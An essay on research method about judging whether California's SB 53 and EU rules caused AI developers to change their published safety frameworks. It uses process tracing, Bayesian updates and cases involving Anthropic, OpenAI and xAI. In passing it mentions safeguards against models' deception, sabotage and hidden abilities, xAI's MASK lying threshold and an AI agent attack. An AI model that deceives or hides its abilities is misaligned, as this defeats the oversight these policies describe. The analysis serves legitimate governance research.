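The calculation depends on the developers acting independently. If a serious incident happened in the same ten days, all five might have edited their pages in response. Companies also copy one another, so a cautious edit by one company's lawyer could lead the other four to make similar edits. An analyst should check what else happened in those ten days and whether the edits concern the subject of the ruling.

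Counting more pages doesn't solve this problem, because one decision can change many pages. For example, a lawyer might edit all 30 of a developer's pages about safety at once. The number of independent decisions stays about the same as the number of developers, so it is safer to score each developer once, by whether it removed or added relevant facts in the period.

Archives also have gaps. If a service saved copies of a page on 1 June and 20 July, researchers can't tell whether an edit between those dates came before or after a ruling on 2 July. A sentence missing from a page may have moved to another one, as Zhu found with some commitments in frameworks. Researchers who want to study the next ruling would benefit from saving daily copies now, along with each developer's list of page addresses, because they can't go back and save the pages as they were before a surprise ruling.

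## Evidence of motive

With only six or ten companies, a study can rarely show what a law did on average, but it can still examine why one developer changed one sentence. Social scientists do this by process tracing. They list the steps by which a suspected cause would have led to the change, then look for traces of each step in documents, dates and testimony. If legal caution was the cause, somebody at the developer would have had to learn of the duty, decide that the sentence was risky, and change it before publication.

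### Required evidence and telltale evidence

If a disclosure law caused a change, certain evidence must exist. For example, if SB 53's publication duties led a developer to delete a promise, the deletion must have come after July 2025, when the bill gained those duties. Researchers call this a hoop test. An explanation that fails is ruled out, but passing proves little because every other change from late 2025 passes too. The test rules out SB 53's publication duties as the cause of changes in OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which predates them.

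Some evidence would hardly ever exist unless the law had caused the change. An example is an email in which a lawyer asks a colleague to remove the number of trial participants from a safety document because of SB 53. Researchers call this a smoking gun. Finding such an email nearly proves that the law caused the change, but not finding one is much weaker evidence that it didn't, because companies seldom publish such emails.

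### Two updates with invented numbers

Most evidence falls between these extremes, and probabilities help show how much it should change our minds. Suppose we start with a 30% belief that the law caused a particular change. If we would see the evidence with probability L when the law was the cause, and with probability R when it wasn't, Bayes' rule gives

new belief = 0.3L / (0.3L + 0.7R)

Say a developer has dropped a number from its framework, and our starting belief that the law was the cause is 30%. We think dropping the number is 40% likely if the law was the cause and 30% likely if something else was, so our belief rises to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.21), or about 36%. Now say the evidence is instead that the new passage copies the wording of the statute. We think this is 60% likely if the law was the cause and 2% likely if it wasn't, so our belief rises from the same 30% to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.014),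 or about 93%.

| Evidence | Likely if the law was the cause | Likely if it wasn't | Belief, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number disappears | 40% | 30% | 36% |
| Wording copied from the statute | 60% | 2% | 93% |
| No copied wording | 40% | 98% | 15% |
| The date fits | 100% | 60% | 42% |
| The date is too early | 0% | 40% | 0% |

The copied wording is strong evidence because 60% is thirty times 2%, so the 2% estimate needs the most scrutiny. It may be too low, because SB 53's drafters borrowed from developers' existing frameworks, and a phrase that looks copied from the statute may be older than the statute. If the chance that the phrase would have appeared anyway is 20% instead of 2%, the belief rises only to 56%. Searching frameworks from before July 2025 for the same phrase would help settle this.

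The 30% for a dropped number can't be much lower either, because before SB 53 imposed any publication duties, developers were already loosening most of the commitments they changed.

Weak clues can add up. Three dropped numbers, each 40% likely under one explanation and 30% likely under the other, would together raise the probability of the first explanation from 30% to about 50%. This holds only if the three omissions were separate decisions. If one editor cut all three together, they amount to little more than one clue.

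The 93% is also a belief about the wording, not the detail. A developer can copy a sentence from the statute and still publish every sample size it used to. Suppose copied wording is 60% likely if the law reduced the document's detail and 50% likely if it didn't. If the probability that the law reduced detail was 30% beforehand, finding copied wording raises it only to 34%.

### Anthropic's compliance framework

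The clearest sign of SB 53's influence on any developer's documents is Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, issued on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before the law took effect. Anthropic already had its Responsible Scaling Policy and had little reason to write a second framework without a legal duty. It announced that the new document would serve as its compliance framework for SB 53 and other rules, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and could go beyond the law or differ from it.

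The wording fits this account. Anthropic promises in its compliance framework to publish a changelog with justifications within thirty days of any material update, and Zhu found that this promise follows the statute almost word for word. The statute requires the justification but not the changelog.

Anthropic almost certainly wrote its compliance framework, and at least one clause in it, because of SB 53. The evidence on whether the law made Anthropic's safety documents more or less detailed is poor. Anthropic described the framework as mostly "an evolution of practices we've followed for years", which suggests that much of the content wasn't new. Anthropic had also endorsed SB 53 and wanted Congress to pass a federal version, so it had a reason to present the law as a success.

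Earlier versions would help, but Anthropic has withdrawn them from the portal where it hosts the document. According to Zhu, only the version of 24 July 2026 remains, with a changelog describing all four:

| Version | Date | Main change that Anthropic lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 December 2025 | Initial version |
| 1.1 | 2 March 2026 | Revised risk tiers in every category; new tiers for harmful manipulation |
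| 1.2 | 8 June 2026 | Revised thresholds for automated AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 2 | 24 July 2026 | Revised the automated-research threshold again, to match the Responsible Scaling Policy |

Anthropic revised its thresholds in every update to its compliance document and never gave the law as the reason. Version 1.1 came six days after version 3.0 of the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, and version 2 explicitly followed version 3.4 of that policy. In these two updates, the policy seems to have shaped the compliance document rather than the reverse. Version 1.2 came one day before Anthropic published the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A company would normally update its policy before a big release, but it might also do so because a model was getting close to a threshold. The changelog doesn't show whether the new thresholds were higher or lower.

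The withdrawals don't establish concealment, because the host is a compliance portal and may simply show the current document. Still, Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most recent changes to its voluntary policy, while here it doesn't even keep the old text available. At least one reader downloaded version 1, though the portal displayed its pages as images, which made copying awkward. Anyone who still has that file could do a useful comparison in a day.

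### When a commitment moves

Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy no longer contains Anthropic's plans for security audits. Zhu first recorded the passage as removed, then found a weaker counterpart in the compliance framework and reclassified it as moved. The material Anthropic published to explain version 3.0 does not connect the two passages.

| | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Matching passage in the compliance framework |
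|---|---|---|
| Strength of the promise | Plans, and what Anthropic expects them to include | Stated as current practice |
| Review | Independent validation of threat models and risk assessments | Controls "independently reviewed" |
| Audit method | Checks on a sample of controls | Regular testing, method not given |
| Testers | Renowned experts with a record in competitions | Penetration testing, no qualifications given |
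| Who receives the findings | Management | Not given |
| Additions | | Vulnerability disclosure programs, incident exercises |

Anthropic's new passage has fewer checkable facts, although the missing ones could be elsewhere in the compliance framework. The commitment probably has more legal force now, because SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking the framework it publishes under the law. If the commitment claim is right, a lawyer moving a promise into that document would want to remove the particulars that disappeared here, but an editor who wanted a shorter document might have removed them too.

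Anthropic removed the audit plans from its voluntary policy in February 2026, but the surviving text of its compliance framework is from July. If the framework already contained the matching passage in December, Anthropic never stopped publishing some version of the commitment. If Anthropic added the passage later, there was a gap of up to five months.

Developers can also weaken a commitment by moving it. Zhu counts a commitment as moved if it survives only in a section of recommendations to the industry, where the developer no longer commits to it. Zhu found eight moves of either kind across twelve revisions, and developers did not announce six of the moves.

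It makes sense to score detail in the policy alone and then across all the developer's standing documents. Suppose the old policy stated 24 facts from a list of 40, and the new one states 16. If the compliance framework contains five of the missing facts, detail fell from 0.60 to 0.40 in the policy but only to about 0.53 across all the documents.

### Words that point to Europe

Copied vocabulary can also help identify which law influenced a document, which is hard to do by comparing companies. California's SB 53 uses the term "catastrophic risk", while European lawmakers wrote about "systemic risk". Anthropic's changelog refers to four systemic risk categories, and one of them, harmful manipulation, is outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so that part of the document seems to respond to European law.

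OpenAI published a similar document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. OpenAI said it explains how the company's practices match legal requirements, including SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on identifying, analysing and accepting systemic risk. It covers risk tiers in section 2.4 and updates in section 7.1, the same section numbers as in Anthropic's document. This could be a coincidence, but it is more likely that the companies worked from the same legal template or that OpenAI's staff had read Anthropic's version.

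The most interesting case is xAI's, because xAI replaced a number with legal terms within one sentence. In December 2025, it required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models lie, to deploy a model. In June 2026, five weeks before European enforcement was due to begin, it replaced this with "systemic risk acceptance criteria" for each risk, including a margin of security. These terms come from the Code, whose safety chapter xAI had signed.

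This is strong evidence that European rules influenced the rewrite, but much weaker evidence that they caused xAI to drop its MASK limit, since a developer can adopt the Code's terms and still keep a benchmark limit. xAI may have decided that MASK was out of date, or its models may have been close to the limit. It published no explanation, so the next step would be to check how its latest models scored on MASK.

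### Reasons that developers give

A developer's stated reason for a change is weak evidence if the developer would probably have given the same reason whatever the real cause. Companies would much rather cite safety than fear of a lawsuit. Suppose a developer cites safety 90% of the time when the law had nothing to do with a change, and 70% of the time when fear of the law was the real cause. A reader who initially saw a 30% chance that the law caused the change should then lower that estimate only to 25% after the developer cites safety. The same weakness affects redaction notes and Anthropic's explanation of Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0.

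A company's stated reason for a change is more credible when it makes the company look a little worse. Microsoft, for example, attributed its move from six-monthly to yearly framework reviews to regulatory obligations. The EU Code and SB 53 both require a review at least once a year. Together, the stated legal reason and the match with the legal minimum are good evidence that the law influenced the change. But the law allowed Microsoft to keep its six-month schedule, so "regulatory obligations" could be a polite way of describing a wish to do less work. The change also isn't a loss of detail, since Microsoft stated an exact interval both times.

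Zhu's corpus has few changes like this one, but more could be found with the method Mojica-Hanke and colleagues used in their November 2026 study of AI Act mentions on Hugging Face. They searched cards, discussions, and the notes that people attached to 73 million saved edits (commits). Two people then sorted the matches by hand and agreed on 96% of them.

More than half of the roughly 3,300 matches were false or not in English. Most of the false ones came from the abbreviation "AIA", which is also the language code for Arosi, spoken in the Solomon Islands. Only 132 commits mentioned the Act, about one in 550,000. Of those, 63 added or changed statements about compliance, for example by adding a transparency section to a card.

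In one discussion, the owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two image generators, explained that they had retired the models partly to tidy up their range and partly to "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" under the Act. Without that discussion, an analyst could only have guessed at these reasons. But since the owners gave more than one, their account doesn't support attributing the retirement to the law alone.

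The count can't show how much the law changed documentation, because the search finds only people who named the Act, and many companies handle compliance in private. People who delete a risky sentence have good reason not to mention the law, unlike people who add a transparency section, so the sample favours changes that add material. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also collected the messages but not the edits, so they can't say whether a card gained or lost facts. They took only one snapshot, in September 2026, so the results don't show a trend.

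The same search would still be worth running on frontier developers' own pages, with terms such as "SB 53" and "regulatory". Searching for whole phrases from the statutes would also find passages that copy a law's wording without naming it.

### Lawyers

Law firms publish summaries of new laws to attract clients, and these show what developers could have heard. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) appeared eight days after the governor signed the bill. ZwillGen advised that developers might need to update existing protocols and model cards to make them as specific as the law requires. It also warned that misleading statements could now bring civil liability. It said legal teams would need to work out which protocols and test results they could safely withhold, and told developers to be careful about redacting too much.

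Like the law itself, this advice gives developers reasons to write both more and less detail. It supports one step in the legal-caution explanation, that lawyers told developers about the liability. It doesn't show that any developer acted on the warning or that any lawyer recommended vaguer promises, though a law firm would be unlikely to put that recommendation on its website.

The private advice would be much stronger evidence of motive, but it is confidential. The lack of damning advice in the public record is therefore very weak evidence that none exists. If a damning memo had a 2% chance of leaking, not having seen one would lower the probability that it exists only from 30% to 29.6%.

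### Legislators and courts

Companies usually want something when they tell legislators what a bill will do. That applies both to Anthropic's letter supporting SB 53 and to the trade groups' complaints about it. A company's position can also change. OpenAI criticised SB 1047 in 2024, but in August 2026, just after it had to explain the Hugging Face attack, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI vuole maggiori controlli sui modelli AI*. The changes it wanted were about monitoring models during training and testing and about computer security, not about publishing more. OpenAI's lawyers could therefore have been trimming its system cards that same month.

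A court case could produce better evidence, because a judge can order a company to hand over internal documents. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta called the company's safety promises deceptive. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found.

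The reported claims in the lawsuit are public nuisance and unfair competition, not a breach of SB 53. California's unfair competition law is much older, so developers already faced some risk from misleading safety promises before 2026. If they now make their promises vaguer, the lawsuit may be the reason, which makes SB 53's effect harder to isolate.

Bonta blamed a culture at OpenAI that put growth and fast development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That resembles the explanation that competition causes missing detail, but Bonta is suing the company he was describing, and he was talking about how OpenAI tested its models rather than how it wrote its documents.

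California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office has had trouble getting internal evidence. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports its complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. No court has tested any of these allegations. If the case goes ahead, the most useful evidence would be dated drafts of safety documents that show who changed what. Lawyers' comments on the drafts would probably stay confidential.

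### Former employees

People who worked on a safety document may know why a sentence was removed. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about training data in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*. Outsiders can rarely check a developer's disclosures, so the push to verify them may have to come from people who know they are wrong, such as data workers and suppliers.

But the people who speak out are not typical of those who left. In *New Report from Tech Watchdogs Exposes OpenAI's Troubled History* (2025), the campaign groups The Midas Project and The Tech Oversight Project drew on public statements from dozens of former OpenAI employees. They alleged broken safety commitments, restrictive non-disclosure agreements and threats to employees' shares. If such agreements kept other former employees quiet, their silence isn't evidence that nothing happened. The groups published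 the report in June 2025, too early for SB 53's publication duties to have caused the alleged broken commitments.

SB 53 now protects employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the Act. Deleting a sample size is usually neither, so a former employee who described the deletion might have no protection under this law. A researcher may also know that a number in the draft was missing from the published card without knowing who cut it. A specific account, such as "On 3 November, legal asked for the number to be removed", would be far more useful than "the company stopped caring about safety".

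### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. According to its system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, it was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The company did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold.

Five days later, Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported an accusation from The Midas Project. The group said that the Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards against deception, sabotage and hidden abilities for a model with High cybersecurity risk, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place. If so, OpenAI had broken its own framework, which SB 53 forbids.

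OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to the system card, where it had explained that the extra safeguards apply only if High cybersecurity risk occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, though the company conceded that it has no definitive way to measure autonomy and relies on substitute tests.

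Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As of November 2026, no public finding appears to have settled whether OpenAI broke the law.

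The disputed wording fails a hoop test as an effect of SB 53, because OpenAI wrote it in April 2025, before SB 53 became law. The explanation of that wording in the system card passes, because it came five weeks after the law took effect. A company that has to follow its own framework also has good reason to publish a narrow reading of it. But OpenAI might have explained the rule without the law, because this was the first model to trigger it.

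The dispute also showed developers that a definite promise can hurt them, so if the commitment claim is right, OpenAI should have loosened its wording afterwards. Zhu lists no new version of the Preparedness Framework after April 2025. In May, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, which assigns each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories. This is more definite than OpenAI's earlier wording, which counts against the claim.

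It also gave critics something new to check. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), a Romanian report relaying Fortune, describes The Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI had published no tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI denied breaking the law, and it had assessed both models under the Preparedness Framework. A developer could assign tiers without publishing them, so their absence from the cards doesn't prove a breach. If OpenAI's next revision drops the tiers, this complaint will be a plausible reason, since it came before the revision.

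Critics have motives too. The Midas Project campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, and both it and Encode exist to press for stricter treatment of AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 the two groups argued again that a plain reading of the Preparedness Framework put OpenAI's models at the framework's highest danger level for hacking. A group that reads every ambiguity against the company will sometimes be right, and its motives matter little when anyone can check its reading against the public text. They matter more for claims about what happened inside OpenAI. The Midas Project also runs a public log of edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. Researchers can check each entry against archived copies, so the log is more useful to them than the group's opinion about why a company made the edit.
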